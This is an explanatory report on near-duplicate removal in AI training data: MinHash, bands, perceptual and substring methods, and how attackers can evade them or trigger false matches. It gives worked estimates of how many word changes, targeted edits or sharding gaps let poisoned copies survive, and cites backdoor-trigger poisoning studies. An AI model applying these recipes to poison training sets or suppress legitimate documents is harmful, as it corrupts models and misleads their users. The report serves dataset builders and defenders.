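# How near-duplicate removal in AI training data can be evaded or turned against legitimate documents

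## How near-duplicate removal works and how it can be abused

Near-duplicate removal is a step in preparing AI training data. A program looks for texts or images that are almost the same, groups them, and usually keeps one item from each group. The builder of the training set decides what counts as "almost the same" by choosing a measure of similarity and a threshold. A billion documents make about 5 × 10^17 pairs, far too many to compare directly, so the program computes a short fingerprint for each item and compares the fingerprints.

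This shortcut can be manipulated. Someone who wants a model to learn from many copies of a harmful text can evade removal by varying the copies until their fingerprints no longer match. Someone who wants to keep a legitimate text out of the training set can create a crafted false match, a different text whose fingerprint matches the legitimate one, so that the program may discard the legitimate text.

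### Why builders remove duplicates

Web text is full of repetition. Mirror sites republish the same articles, and companies paste the same terms and conditions onto thousands of pages. The crawler that collects the pages can also add duplicates when different links lead to the same page, as Hugging Face notes in its account of building FineWeb, an open collection of about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English web text.

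Lee and colleagues (2022), whose results *Merlin* (2026) summarises, showed that removing repeated passages from training data cuts the text a model reproduces word for word by a factor of about ten. It also reduces the overlap between training data and the test sets that developers use to measure progress. Repeats also waste computation. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text of which 10% came from a pool of repeated documents. In the worst case, at roughly 100 to 150 repeats per document, a model with 344 million parameters did only as well as one trained without repeats using 67% of the computation. Those repeats were exact copies, but near-copies also add to memorisation, at about 0.8 of the rate of exact ones, according to work by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye that *Merlin* also cites.

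However, removing more duplicates does not always improve the training data. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) first removed duplicates across all 96 web snapshots they had taken from the non-profit Common Crawl. Models trained on the result hardly improved. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that remained was of worse quality than the nine tenths that was removed. Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked better, and FineWeb uses that method. A page that appears in several snapshots can therefore appear several times in the dataset.

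### Exact and near-duplicate matching

Exact removal computes a cryptographic hash of each document, a fixed-length code such as the 256 bits that SHA-256 produces, and discards any document whose code matches an earlier one. Changing a single comma gives a completely different code, so this method misses pages that are identical except for the date at the top. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that on 13,197 prompts that users had typed into a chatbot, exact matching caught 5.81% as duplicates, while MinHash, the standard method for near-duplicates in text, caught 31.32%.

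Most pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of a language model's training) use one or both of these methods on whole documents, according to *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026). Removing exact duplicates first leaves fewer documents for the more compute-intensive near-duplicate search. In the pipeline for the open model K2-V2, this step cut 48.83 billion documents to 40.21 billion, according to *K2-V2* (2025).

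### Two sentences, step by step

MinHash is easiest to follow on a small case. Take these two sentences:

- The city closed the bridge on Monday after engineers found cracks.
- The city closed the bridge on Tuesday after engineers found cracks.

The program first cuts each text into shingles, which are short, overlapping runs of consecutive words, and then treats the text as the set of its shingles. With three-word shingles, each sentence has nine. The changed word appears in three of them, so the sentences share six shingles and have twelve different shingles between them. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of shared shingles divided by the total number of different shingles, or 6/12 = 0.5.

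Longer shingles make the measure stricter. With five-word shingles, the same sentences share only two of twelve, a similarity of about 0.17. A single word matters much less in a long document. Changing one in the middle of a 1,000-word article alters five of its 996 five-word shingles and leaves the similarity at 0.99.

Computing Jaccard similarity for every pair would still take too long. A MinHash signature replaces the set of shingles with a short list of numbers. The program runs each of a document's shingles through a hash function, which turns it into a random-looking number, and records only the smallest number. It repeats this with many hash functions. The table shows the twelve shingles with invented values for four functions.

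| Shingle | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the city closed | both | 57 | 40 | 66 | 74 |
| city closed the | both | 23 | 88 | 31 | 49 |
| closed the bridge | both | 81 | 12 | 90 | 36 |
| the bridge on | both | 64 | 59 | 52 | 85 |
| bridge on monday | Monday | 39 | 71 | 44 | 21 |
| on monday after | Monday | 92 | 26 | 79 | 58 |
| monday after engineers | Monday | 18 | 95 | 28 | 97 |
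| after engineers found | both | 45 | 34 | 15 | 62 |
| engineers found cracks | both | 70 | 63 | 87 | 43 |
| bridge on tuesday | Tuesday | 33 | 20 | 61 | 68 |
| on tuesday after | Tuesday | 76 | 47 | 38 | 11 |
| tuesday after engineers | Tuesday | 50 | 83 | 73 | 30 |
| **Smallest, Monday sentence** | | 18 | 12 | 15 | 21 |
| **Smallest, Tuesday sentence** | | 23 | 12 | 15 | 11 |

The two signatures agree in two of four places, which matches the Jaccard similarity. The two values are equal on average because the signatures agree under a hash when the smallest number in its column, across all twelve shingles, belongs to a shingle that both sentences contain. Under hash 2, the smallest number is 12 and belongs to "closed the bridge", which is in both sentences, so both signatures contain 12. Under hash 1, it is 18 and belongs to "monday after engineers", which the Tuesday sentence lacks, so that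 sentence's signature must have a larger number there.

The two values therefore agree exactly when the smallest number overall belongs to a shingle that both texts contain. If the hash function behaves randomly, each of the twelve shingles is equally likely to have that number. Six of the twelve are in both texts, so the chance of agreement is 6/12. For any two documents, the chance of agreement equals their Jaccard similarity, s. The Made of Bugs blog post *Finding near-duplicates with Jaccard similarity and MinHash* describes this as drawing a random shingle from the two documents combined and checking whether both contain it.

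The probability that two documents match comes from the random choice of hash functions. Once a builder has fixed the functions, the result for any given pair is also fixed, and anyone who has the functions can compute it. Keeping the functions secret is one possible defence.

### Bands and the match probability

Signatures are short, but comparing every pair would still take about 5 × 10^17 comparisons for a billion documents. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids this by putting similar items in the same bucket more often than dissimilar ones, so the program only looks for matches within each bucket. For MinHash, the program divides each signature into groups of values called bands, and two documents match if they agree on every value in at least one band.

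Suppose hash functions 1 and 2 form one band and hash functions 3 and 4 form another. The Monday sentence has the values (18, 12) and (15, 21), and the Tuesday sentence has (23, 12) and (15, 11). The sentences don't match on both values in either band, so the program misses the pair. It would have found the pair if hash functions 2 and 3 had formed a band, because both sentences have the values 12 and 15 there.

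The general formula follows in four steps, for b bands of r values each:

1. One MinHash value agrees with probability s.
2. All r values in a band agree with probability s^r.
3. A band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
4. At least one band matches with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

For the two sentences, with s = 0.5 and two bands of two, this gives 44%.

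FineWeb uses five-word shingles and 112 hash functions, split into 14 bands of 8. Penedo and colleagues chose this setting to catch documents that are at least 75% similar. The table shows their published match rates alongside rates calculated from the formula for two other settings. RefinedWeb, the earlier dataset they modelled their method on, uses 450 bands of 20. GPT-3's developers used ten hash values, and Made of Bugs takes their description to mean that all ten had to match.

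| Jaccard similarity | FineWeb (14 bands of 8) | RefinedWeb (450 bands of 20) | GPT-3 (1 band of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% | 11% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | almost 100% | 20% |

FineWeb's similarity threshold is therefore gradual. Its method misses nearly a quarter of pairs at the target similarity of 0.75 and matches more than half of those at 0.70. RefinedWeb's threshold is much sharper but requires 9,000 hash values per document. Penedo and colleagues judged that using less computing and storage justified FineWeb's less precise threshold.

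Two other design choices matter to anyone trying to cheat the system. The first is how the program cleans the text before it makes shingles. The K2-V2 pipeline converts everything to lower case and strips punctuation, so changing capitalization or punctuation has no effect there. The second is whether a shared band is enough to count two documents as duplicates. It is enough in FineWeb, but the pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats MinHash matches only as candidates and then applies an edit-distance test, which measures how many changes turn one text into the other. Its builders still accept some false positives in exchange for speed and coverage.

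### Fingerprints for images and for meaning

Images need a different kind of fingerprint, because resizing or compressing a picture changes nearly every byte of the file. A perceptual hash is a short code that should stay nearly the same through such changes. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, 2020) describes three common ones. The simplest, aHash, converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it to a small grid of pixels, and writes a 1 for each pixel at or above the average brightness and a 0 for each pixel below it. An 8 by 8 grid, for example, gives 64 bits. dHash records whether brightness rises or falls between neighbouring pixels, and pHash does something similar with the image's coarse wave patterns. Other hashes, such as Apple's NeuralHash, derive the bits from a neural network. To compare two images, a program counts the bits in which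 their codes differ and treats the images as duplicates if the count is small enough.

Embeddings let a program compare documents by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers, computed by a neural network, that places similar items close together, and a program usually compares two of them by the angle between them (cosine similarity). *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to compare meaning. It measured the direction in which training on a single document changes a model's parameters, and found that the more capable the model, the more alike these directions were for a text and its translation. A translation shares almost no shingles with its original, but as models become more capable, its effect on training becomes more like that of an exact repeat. SemDeDup, a widely used method, first sorts the embeddings into groups and then looks for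 close pairs within each group. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes using it on a collection of manufacturing texts, with each document represented by the average of the embeddings of its 512-token chunks.

### Clusters and the retention rule

All these methods produce matching pairs, but a builder has to make decisions about groups, so builders usually cluster all items linked by matches, either directly or through other items. In FineWeb, if A matches C and B matches C, all three fall into one cluster, even when A and B share no band.

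Clustering can join documents that have little in common, because document A can resemble B, and B can resemble C, without A resembling C. These chains can also grow very long. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a system that has processed more than 30 billion documents. The system forms no clusters, partly because common boilerplate would link enormous numbers of documents. It drops a document as soon as it shares one band with a document that has precedence.

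The program then applies a retention rule to decide which document in each cluster stays in the training set. FineWeb picks one at random, for example, while K2-V2 prefers curated sources and newer documents. To get a particular document removed, an attacker needs an item that matches it and that the rule keeps instead.

### Why a tolerant fingerprint is easy to match

Cryptographers have precise terms for the ways in which a hash function can fail. Dang (2012), in *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, a guideline from the US standards institute NIST, defines three properties:

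- Preimage resistance: given only a hash value, it is infeasible to find an input that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given an input, it is infeasible to find a different input with the same hash value.
- Collision resistance: it is infeasible to find any two different inputs with the same hash value.

For SHA-256, finding a preimage or a second preimage is expected to take about 2^256 operations, and finding a collision about 2^128. A collision takes fewer operations because any two inputs can form the matching pair.

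Crafting a false match is a second-preimage attack, because the attacker has to match a legitimate document that already exists. Researchers often loosely call this a "collision attack". Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer use that term in their title, then explain that their attacks are technically second preimages. A strict collision, between two items the attacker has made, is much less useful, because the program would only discard one of the attacker's own documents. Preimage attacks matter when the attacker has only a list of fingerprints and not the items behind them.

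No near-duplicate detector can be collision-resistant in the cryptographic sense, because it is designed to give matching fingerprints to items that differ slightly, and two such items are a collision. The 1,000-word article and the version with one changed word have a similarity of 0.99, and FineWeb's setting matches them with near certainty. Anybody can therefore produce a collision, and a second preimage too, by editing one word.

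A builder can still seek a narrower guarantee, that nobody can easily find an *unlike* item that matches a chosen one. Tolerance of small changes makes this hard to provide as well. In a cryptographic hash, the smallest change to the input scrambles about half the output bits (the avalanche effect), so a failed attempt gives no hint about what to try next. Perceptual hashes are designed to lack this effect. A slight change to the image changes the hash slightly or not at all, and the attacker can keep the changes that bring it closer to the target. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer point out that most of the steps in an image hash are also differentiable, so the attacker can use calculus to find the direction in which to alter each pixel.

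With MinHash, an attacker can search for a collision one value at a time, because each value in a signature comes from a single shingle. The attacker needs to match only as many values as one band holds. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (2023) gives an example from outside training data, a system that used MinHash signatures to record which vehicles had passed a checkpoint. An attacker who had the hash functions could compute collisions efficiently. The particular functions in use also let the attacker recover a vehicle's identifier from a signature.

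Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004), in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, distinguish seven versions of the three properties, according to whether the hash function and the target are fixed in advance or drawn at random. They leave out the case in which both are fixed, because an adversary with the answer already written into it would trivially succeed. The definitions therefore don't cover an attack on a published deduplication setting with a chosen target document, where both are fixed. Confidence in such a scheme has to come from attempts to break it.

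### The attacker

The most plausible attacker against a web-scale training set is someone who can publish pages and wait for a crawler to collect them. The attacker can publish many pages at different addresses and write all of their text, but cannot control the legitimate documents, the order of processing or any random choices the program makes.

FineWeb's settings and code are public, but Penedo and colleagues note that companies often treat their data curation methods as trade secrets. An attacker can still make a reasonable guess at undisclosed settings, because dataset builders reuse each other's choices. For example, *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) kept FineWeb's 14 bands of 8 hashes for a collection in more than a thousand languages.

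The attacker can rarely see the result of deduplication. Most companies do not release their training sets, and months may pass between the crawl and a finished model. This matters less where the settings and hash functions are public, because a match depends only on the two documents. The attacker can run the same code on the poisoned copies, or on a crafted text and its public target, and keep editing until the outcome is right. The rest of the pipeline is harder to test in advance, including the quality filters and which other documents join the cluster. With some open datasets, the attacker can check what survived. The FineWeb2 team, for example, published its collection as it stood after deduplication.

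*SteganoBackdoor* (2025) assumes a better-placed attacker, a data supplier who slips a small number of poisoned texts directly into the training corpus. The supplier knows how the model splits text into tokens but cannot see its parameters or training configuration, and prepares the texts offline using a substitute model. This attacker does not need to wait for a crawler, and may be able to pass the texts off as coming from a curated source, which some retention rules favour.

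### Four aims

Attackers evade deduplication to get many copies of a poisoned document into the training data. A poisoned document is one placed there to change what a model learns. A hundred copies make 4,950 pairs, and a single match is enough to get a copy removed, so each copy has to differ enough from all the others. Because FineWeb deduplicates each snapshot separately, a page that stays online for years could enter it without any rewriting, once for every snapshot that captured it, up to 96 times.

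To remove a chosen document, an attacker needs a crafted text that is falsely matched to it as a duplicate and a retention rule that keeps the crafted text instead. The attacker might want to keep a critical report or a rival's documentation out of a model's knowledge. How good the crafted text has to be depends on whether filtering or duplicate removal comes first. FineWeb runs its quality filters first, so the text must pass as ordinary prose before it can displace anything. FineWeb2 removes duplicates first, so a crude text could displace a legitimate one and then be filtered out itself, leaving neither in the training set.

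An attacker can replace a document with an altered version without causing a false match. The attacker copies an article, changes a name, a figure or a link, and publishes the copy. The detector correctly matches the two as near-duplicates, so a better detector would not prevent the attack, which succeeds if the retention rule keeps the altered copy.

Inflating a document's apparent popularity works only where builders treat the number of copies as a sign of quality. The K2-V2 pipeline keeps one web document per cluster but repeats it in the training data three times if the cluster had 2 to 5 members, and up to ten times if it had more than 1,000. One extra copy therefore triples a document's weight, while a thousand extra copies raise it only tenfold. FineWeb2 also repeats documents up to ten times, but bases the number on how often its quality filters reject documents from clusters of each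 size. The filters reject the most heavily copied documents at a high rate, so these get no extra weight, and an attacker would do better with a moderate number of copies than with a very large number. Unlike copies meant to evade removal, these copies have to match one another, so a builder who loosens the matching threshold to catch more disguised copies also makes inflation easier.

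## Estimating how much rewording lets text copies through

A builder can use a text pipeline's shingle length, number of bands and number of values per band to estimate how many words an attacker must change in each copy of a poisoned document for most copies to survive. Except where a source is named, the estimates below are this report's own calculations from published settings, not measurements of a running pipeline.

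### One edited copy

With five-word shingles, changing one word in the middle of a text replaces five shingles with five new ones. Changes that are close together replace fewer shingles because they fall within some of the same ones. Changing twenty words in a row replaces only 24 shingles, while changing twenty words that are at least five words apart replaces 100.

A 504-word document has 500 five-word shingles. Changing 20 single words, spaced well apart, replaces 100 of those shingles and leaves 400 intact. The original and the edited copy then share 400 of 600 different shingles, a similarity of 0.67. FineWeb's 14 bands of 8 hashes would match the two texts with probability 1 − (1 − 0.667^8)^14, or about 43%.

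For this document, a copy with k spaced changes has a similarity to the original of (100 − k)/(100 + k). Similarity depends on the proportion of words changed, so a document twice as long needs twice as many changes to reach the same similarity. At 100 changes, or one every five words, the copy shares no shingles with the original.

An attacker can also do better than random edits. Someone who has the hash functions can see which shingle supplies each value in the signature. Changing a word in one such shingle per band, at most 14 changes in all, guarantees that the filter won't match the copy to the original.

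### Many copies at once

The copies also have to avoid matching each other. Two copies edited independently differ more from each other than either does from the original. If each copy has 20 changes, a shingle from the original survives in both with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The copies then share about 320 of 680 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.47, and FineWeb's setting matches them only about 3% of the time.

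Even a small chance of matching per pair adds up when an attacker publishes many copies. In published poisoning experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. If an attacker publishes 250 copies and each pair has a 3.3% chance of matching, each copy will match about eight of the other 249 on average. The table shows how quickly this number falls as the attacker changes more words.

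| Words changed per copy | Similarity to original | Chance of matching original | Similarity between copies | Chance that two copies match | Expected matches per copy, among 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (2%) | 0.82 | 96% | 0.68 | 48% | 120 |
| 20 (4%) | 0.67 | 43% | 0.47 | 3.3% | 8.3 |
| 30 (6%) | 0.54 | 9.5% | 0.32 | 0.17% | 0.43 |
| 35 (7%) | 0.48 | 4.0% | 0.27 | 0.04% | 0.09 |

At 20 changes, large clusters form, and FineWeb keeps one document from each. Copies average eight matches, but some have none because the matches are unevenly distributed. A fifth of each copy's shingles are new, so each value in its signature has a one in five chance of coming from a shingle that no other copy contains. A band with even one such value cannot match. The probability that all 14 bands contain one is (1 − 0.8^8)^14, so about 8% of the copies cannot match any other copy.

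Many more copies could match but by chance do not. Tracking the values in each band gives an estimate that about a quarter of the copies go unmatched in total. More than 60 of the 250 copies would then survive, because deduplication keeps every unmatched copy and one from each cluster. A builder who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that 20 changes have almost no effect.

To cut the expected number of matches per copy to 0.1, the attacker must lower the similarity between copies to about 0.27. That takes about 35 changes per copy, or 7% of the words. The 250 copies would then contain about 12 matching pairs on average. Each pair leads to the removal of at most one document, so at least 238 copies should survive.

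These figures rest on several approximations:

- No shingle occurs twice in the document.
- The attacker chooses the places to change at random and independently for each copy, with the changes far enough apart not to overlap.
- Every change creates shingles that appear in no other copy.
- The pipeline's text cleaning does not undo any of the changes.

The assumption about new shingles favours the attacker. Most words have only a few good synonyms, so some copies would have the same replacement in the same place, and the attacker would need more changes. But an attacker who can run the pipeline's code can discard drafts that match. At 20 changes, about 3,300 drafts would contain 250 that cannot match one another, for the reason given above. The figure of 35 is therefore a reasonable guide when the attacker doesn't test copies first, but defenders can't rely on it when the attacker does. An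 attacker can also use a language model to rewrite the whole text for each copy, which changes far more than 7% of the words.

### Comparing band settings

Published pipelines use very different settings. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, describes 26 bands of 11. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) uses 40 bands of 20 to catch pages about 90% similar. *D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for selecting training documents, reports 20 bands of 1. The next table applies these settings, and those of FineWeb and RefinedWeb, to the same 504-word English document with five-word shingles, and leaves out any later checks.

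| Setting | Chance of matching original, 20 changes | Expected matches per copy, among 250, 20 changes | Changes per copy for fewer than 0.1 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 (20 bands of 1) | almost 100% | 249 | 100 |
| FineWeb (14 bands of 8) | 43% | 8.3 | 35 |
| Olmo 3 (26 bands of 11) | 26% | 1.6 | 27 |
| RefinedWeb (450 bands of 20) | 13% | 0.03 | 19 |
| Japanese web corpus (40 bands of 20) | 1.2% | 0.003 | 16 |

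RefinedWeb's sharper threshold makes it easier to evade than FineWeb, although it computes 80 times as many hash values per document. RefinedWeb's match rate drops steeply below a similarity of 0.75, while FineWeb's falls slowly enough that FineWeb still catches a few pairs at 0.5. This makes a moderate difference against one copy, but when there are hundreds of copies, most of the protection comes from the small chance that a pair will match despite low similarity.

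The D4 setting, at the other extreme, matches two documents if they agree on any one of 20 values. Even two 500-shingle documents with one shingle in common match about 2% of the time, and an attacker would have to change every fifth word to be sure of avoiding a match. Used alone, though, the setting would also link huge numbers of unrelated pages through stock phrases. Tirumala and colleagues describe it as the default in Spark, a widely used data-processing system, and state no similarity threshold. They also report that many templated texts remained after this step. Twenty bands of one value each should have caught those texts, so the step probably included a threshold that the paper leaves out. A pipeline configured this way may therefore not have the protection shown in the table.

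These numbers are easy to misprint. The main text of *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) gives the setting as 20 bands of 450, and the D4 paper repeats it. The RefinedWeb appendix gives 450 bands of 20, which fits the match rates it reports. With 20 bands of 450, the program would match two documents that are 99% similar only about a fifth of the time. Builders can avoid this error by checking the values in the code they run.

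Some pipelines compute the actual Jaccard similarity of each pair of documents that share a band, and count the pair as duplicates only if the similarity reaches a threshold. This reduces false matches, but it also makes evasion easier, because pairs with low similarity that happen to share a band no longer count. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web text, uses three-word shingles and 16 bands of 4, and accepts only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.80. If the pipeline relied on the bands alone, an attacker with 250 copies of the 504-word document would need to make more than 100 changes in each. With the check, 12 changes in each copy lower the similarity between copies to about 0.76, so none of the copies count as duplicates.

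The same thing happens with the method RefinedWeb adapted. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used 450 bands of 20 and then required both Jaccard similarity and edit similarity to exceed 0.8. Edit similarity is one minus the number of token changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. A few swapped words barely affect it, so rewording evades removal mainly by lowering the Jaccard similarity. Eight changes per copy bring the Jaccard similarity between copies to 0.73. RefinedWeb's bands alone would still match about 60% of such pairs, but the Jaccard test rejects them. Penedo and colleagues left both similarity checks out of RefinedWeb because they cared more about finding duplicates than about avoiding false matches.

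Longer shingles have a similar effect. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) describes a pipeline that uses 13-word shingles with a similarity threshold of 0.8. One isolated change destroys 13 shingles instead of five. If the threshold were exact, four changes in each 504-word copy would be enough to let the copies through, since the similarity between them would fall to about 0.67.

### Removing repeated passages

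MinHash compares whole documents, but some pipelines also look for long passages repeated word for word. The method of Lee and colleagues joins all the documents into one long string and builds a suffix array, a list of every position in the string, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Identical passages end up next to each other, so a program can find them in a single scan. The method then removes any repeated passage of 50 tokens or more.

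The researchers chose a 50-token minimum to leave a wide margin of error. Repeats of under 10 tokens are common in ordinary writing, but they found no false positives when they inspected repeats of 25 tokens by hand, and they then doubled that length. The two methods overlap a good deal. Of the documents that MinHash removed from C4, a large web dataset, 77% also contained an exact repeat of at least 50 tokens.

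Pipelines treat repeated passages differently. Lee and colleagues describe removing the passage from one of the two documents that share it. RefinedWeb cuts every occurrence within the part of the corpus it is processing. An attacker who pastes the same paragraph into hundreds of pages could therefore lose every copy, whereas MinHash would keep one document per cluster.

Evenly spaced changes defeat substring removal, which needs 50 identical tokens in a row. Changing one word in every 50 tokens is enough, which is about 13 changes for the 504-word document of roughly 670 tokens. Thirty-five changes scattered at random would often leave a stretch of 50 tokens untouched, and at least one of the 249 other copies would probably contain the same stretch. If the attacker instead makes one change in each block of 14 words, the longest unchanged run is about 27 words, or 36 tokens. The 35 changes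 that get 250 copies past FineWeb's MinHash setting would then get them past substring removal as well.

The version in *Olmo 3* closes part of this loophole. It looks for repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, or about 80 English words. The program removes a whole span, including the short unique fragments inside it, when such strings appear at both ends and cover at least 80% of it. An attacker therefore cannot protect a passage by placing a few new words between long copied blocks. But the rule applies only where there are 500-byte repeats, and about six evenly spaced changes in the 504-word document leave none.

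*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that tests ways of building training sets, uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of items already processed. Its program checks every run of 13 tokens in a paragraph against the record and deletes the paragraph if more than 80% of the runs are already there. Each document is compared with everything processed so far, so a hundred earlier copies are no more likely than one to get the attacker's text deleted. If the 504-word text is a single paragraph, eight spaced changes make about 21% of its runs new, which is enough for the program to keep it.

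The same program leaves any paragraph of fewer than 13 tokens untouched because the developers wanted to protect short lines that recur legitimately, such as ingredients in recipes and options in multiple-choice questions. Poisoned text broken into short lines would pass this step without rewording, although the quality filters might reject it.

### Gaps that need no rewording

An attacker does not have to disguise copies that the program never compares. FineWeb, for example, processes each snapshot separately, so it never compares copies of a page across snapshots. The number of copies of an unchanged page that a model is trained on depends on how much of the data the developer uses. Hugging Face simulated an extreme case with 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. In a random sample of 1 trillion tokens, 5% of the total, most documents appeared up to eight times and some up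 to 16 times.

Closing this gap is technically possible. Yang and colleagues' PUFFER system compares new dataset releases with earlier ones. It stores each release's band values in a permanent index, so the builder does not have to reprocess the old documents. However, *FOLD* (2026), which describes another system for growing datasets, notes that checking each new document takes more computation as the collection grows. FineWeb's developers, Penedo and colleagues, had a different reason for leaving the gap open. Besides deduplicating all the snapshots together, they tried keeping only one document per web address. This cut the data from 20 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion, and models trained on the result did worse.

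Large pipelines create a similar gap when they split a corpus into parts, or shards, to save memory. RefinedWeb divided its crawl into 100 parts and deduplicated each one separately. It also kept a list of the web addresses it had accepted and removed pages at those addresses from later parts. This stops the same page from returning, but not identical text at a different address. If an attacker posts 250 identical copies at different addresses and they fall into the 100 parts at random, about 92 parts receive at least one. Each of those parts keeps one copy, so about 92 copies enter the training set without any rewording.

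*Olmo 3* describes a stricter pipeline, which removes exact duplicates across the whole corpus, then runs MinHash within each of 32 parts and substring removal within each of 56. Copies that differ from one another by a single character get past the exact step. Of 250 such copies, about 32 would survive MinHash, one in each part. If the pipeline then assigned documents to the 56 parts at random, about 18 of the 32 would be the only copy in their part and would remain intact.

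*DataComp-LM* measured how many duplicates sharding leaves behind. Its developers rebuilt RefinedWeb's pipeline with 16 parts, then ran MinHash over the whole result, using 14 bands of 9. This second pass would have removed another 45% of the documents. The figure was 85% for their own dataset, which they had deduplicated with the Bloom filter in 100 parts, but not all of that comes from sharding, because the Bloom filter and MinHash define duplicates differently. The developers saw no sign that the remaining duplicates harmed the models trained on the data, so a builder who judges deduplication only by benchmark scores may have no reason to remove them.

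*SlimPajama-DC* notes that many dataset builders deduplicate web pages, code and books separately, so they miss text that appears in more than one of these sources. An attacker could exploit this by publishing the same passage on a website and in a code repository.

An attacker can also hide a passage inside otherwise different pages. Suppose two unrelated 400-word pages contain the same 100-word passage. They share 96 of 696 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.14, so FineWeb's setting would almost never match them. With 250 host pages, the passage could fill about 43% of each page before the expected number of matches per page exceeded 0.1. Substring removal is a better defence here because it ignores the rest of the page. To get past both methods, the attacker has to keep the passage below 50 tokens or vary its wording.

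### A test with inserted texts

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, tested which inserted texts survive deduplication. Their aim was to protect copyright. A publisher hides distinctive text in its pages and later checks whether a model has learned it, which would show that the developer trained on those pages. Like a poisoner, the publisher needs the text to appear many times and still get through the filters.

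The researchers inserted three kinds of text into the first 10 million tokens of Dolma, an open training dataset:

- Ten copies of a random string of 10 characters, placed inside existing documents.
- Twenty-five identical copies of a coherent English passage of 100 tokens, also placed inside existing documents.
- Twenty-five separate documents of 100 tokens each, all describing the same invented fact in different words. A language model wrote them about "Heritage Pie", a supposed Argentine dessert made with pheasant, okra and papaya.

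They then applied substring removal with a minimum length of 50 tokens, and a document-level filter that used MinHash and an edit similarity threshold of 0.8. Substring removal deleted about half of the identical passages. It missed the random strings, which were too short, and the Heritage Pie documents, whose longest common phrase was "The Heritage Pie is a". The document-level filter removed nothing. The highest edit similarity between any two documents was 0.29 for those with random strings, 0.63 for those with the identical passage and 0.48 for the Heritage Pie texts. The host documents averaged about 300 words, long enough to keep similarity below the threshold even when a passage was repeated word for word.

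Cui and colleagues also built a filter to detect watermarks. It recorded how often each short run of words occurred and how well a language model could predict it. The random strings and identical passages stood out clearly from normal text, but the Heritage Pie documents did not. Using the filter to remove the Heritage Pie documents would also have removed a large part of the ordinary data.

This is direct evidence that varied documents can pass standard deduplication, but the test used only 25 documents rather than hundreds, and each additional copy adds chances to match. The document-level filter was also easier to evade than one using bands alone, because it added an edit similarity threshold. The result for identical passages depends on the removal rule. A pipeline that cuts every occurrence, as RefinedWeb does, should delete more than half of them. Models learned the fact slightly less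 well from differently worded documents than from repeated ones.

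## Checking whether the surviving copies still change a model

Rewording a text to get it past deduplication may also weaken its effect on the model. In the Heritage Pie test, models learned the invented fact slightly less well from differently worded documents than from repeated ones. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker wants the model to reproduce a passage word for word, favour a claim, or misbehave when a prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. Researchers have measured these effects in separate experiments.

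### Repetition and memorisation

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) measured how well models had memorised passages that occur many times in The Pile, a public training dataset. According to the summary in *Merlin*, memorisation rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so each doubling adds roughly the same amount. This helps an attacker only some of whose copies survive. If the relationship held exactly, a builder who removed 190 of 250 copies would prevent only about a quarter of the extra memorisation, because the remaining 60 are about three quarters of the way from one copy to 250 on a logarithmic scale.

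Removing every duplicate would not stop memorisation either. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that three studies found memorised text even where the training data had little or no duplication. All three counted only exact matches as duplicates. A passage they recorded as occurring once could therefore have had many near-copies, and the model may have learned it partly from those.

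### Swapping a few words in each copy

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether near-copies reinforce each other. They wanted to improve copyright traps, hidden passages with the same purpose as the Heritage Pie texts. Earlier traps needed up to 1,000 identical copies, which ordinary deduplication would remove.

The researchers generated 100 passages of 100 tokens each. For each passage they made nine altered versions, replacing some tokens with plausible alternatives predicted by a language model. They hid each passage and its nine versions in a different public-domain book, then fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on the 100 books. They tested how well the model's predictions separated the 100 original passages from 100 similar ones it was not trained on. They report the result as an AUC, the probability that a passage from the training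 data scores higher than an unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

With ten exact copies, the AUC was 0.90. It fell only to 0.87 when each altered version had 4 tokens replaced. With 32 tokens replaced, it was 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy.

The researchers also compared random and evenly spaced token replacements, and measured the longest run of tokens that any two versions of a passage still shared.

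| Tokens replaced, of 100 | AUC, random positions | Longest shared run, random positions | AUC, even spacing | Longest shared run, even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 61 tokens | 0.86 | 41 tokens |
| 8 | 0.84 | 42 tokens | 0.83 | 22 tokens |
| 16 | 0.78 | 26 tokens | 0.75 | 11 tokens |
| 32 | 0.68 | 14 tokens | 0.65 | 6 tokens |

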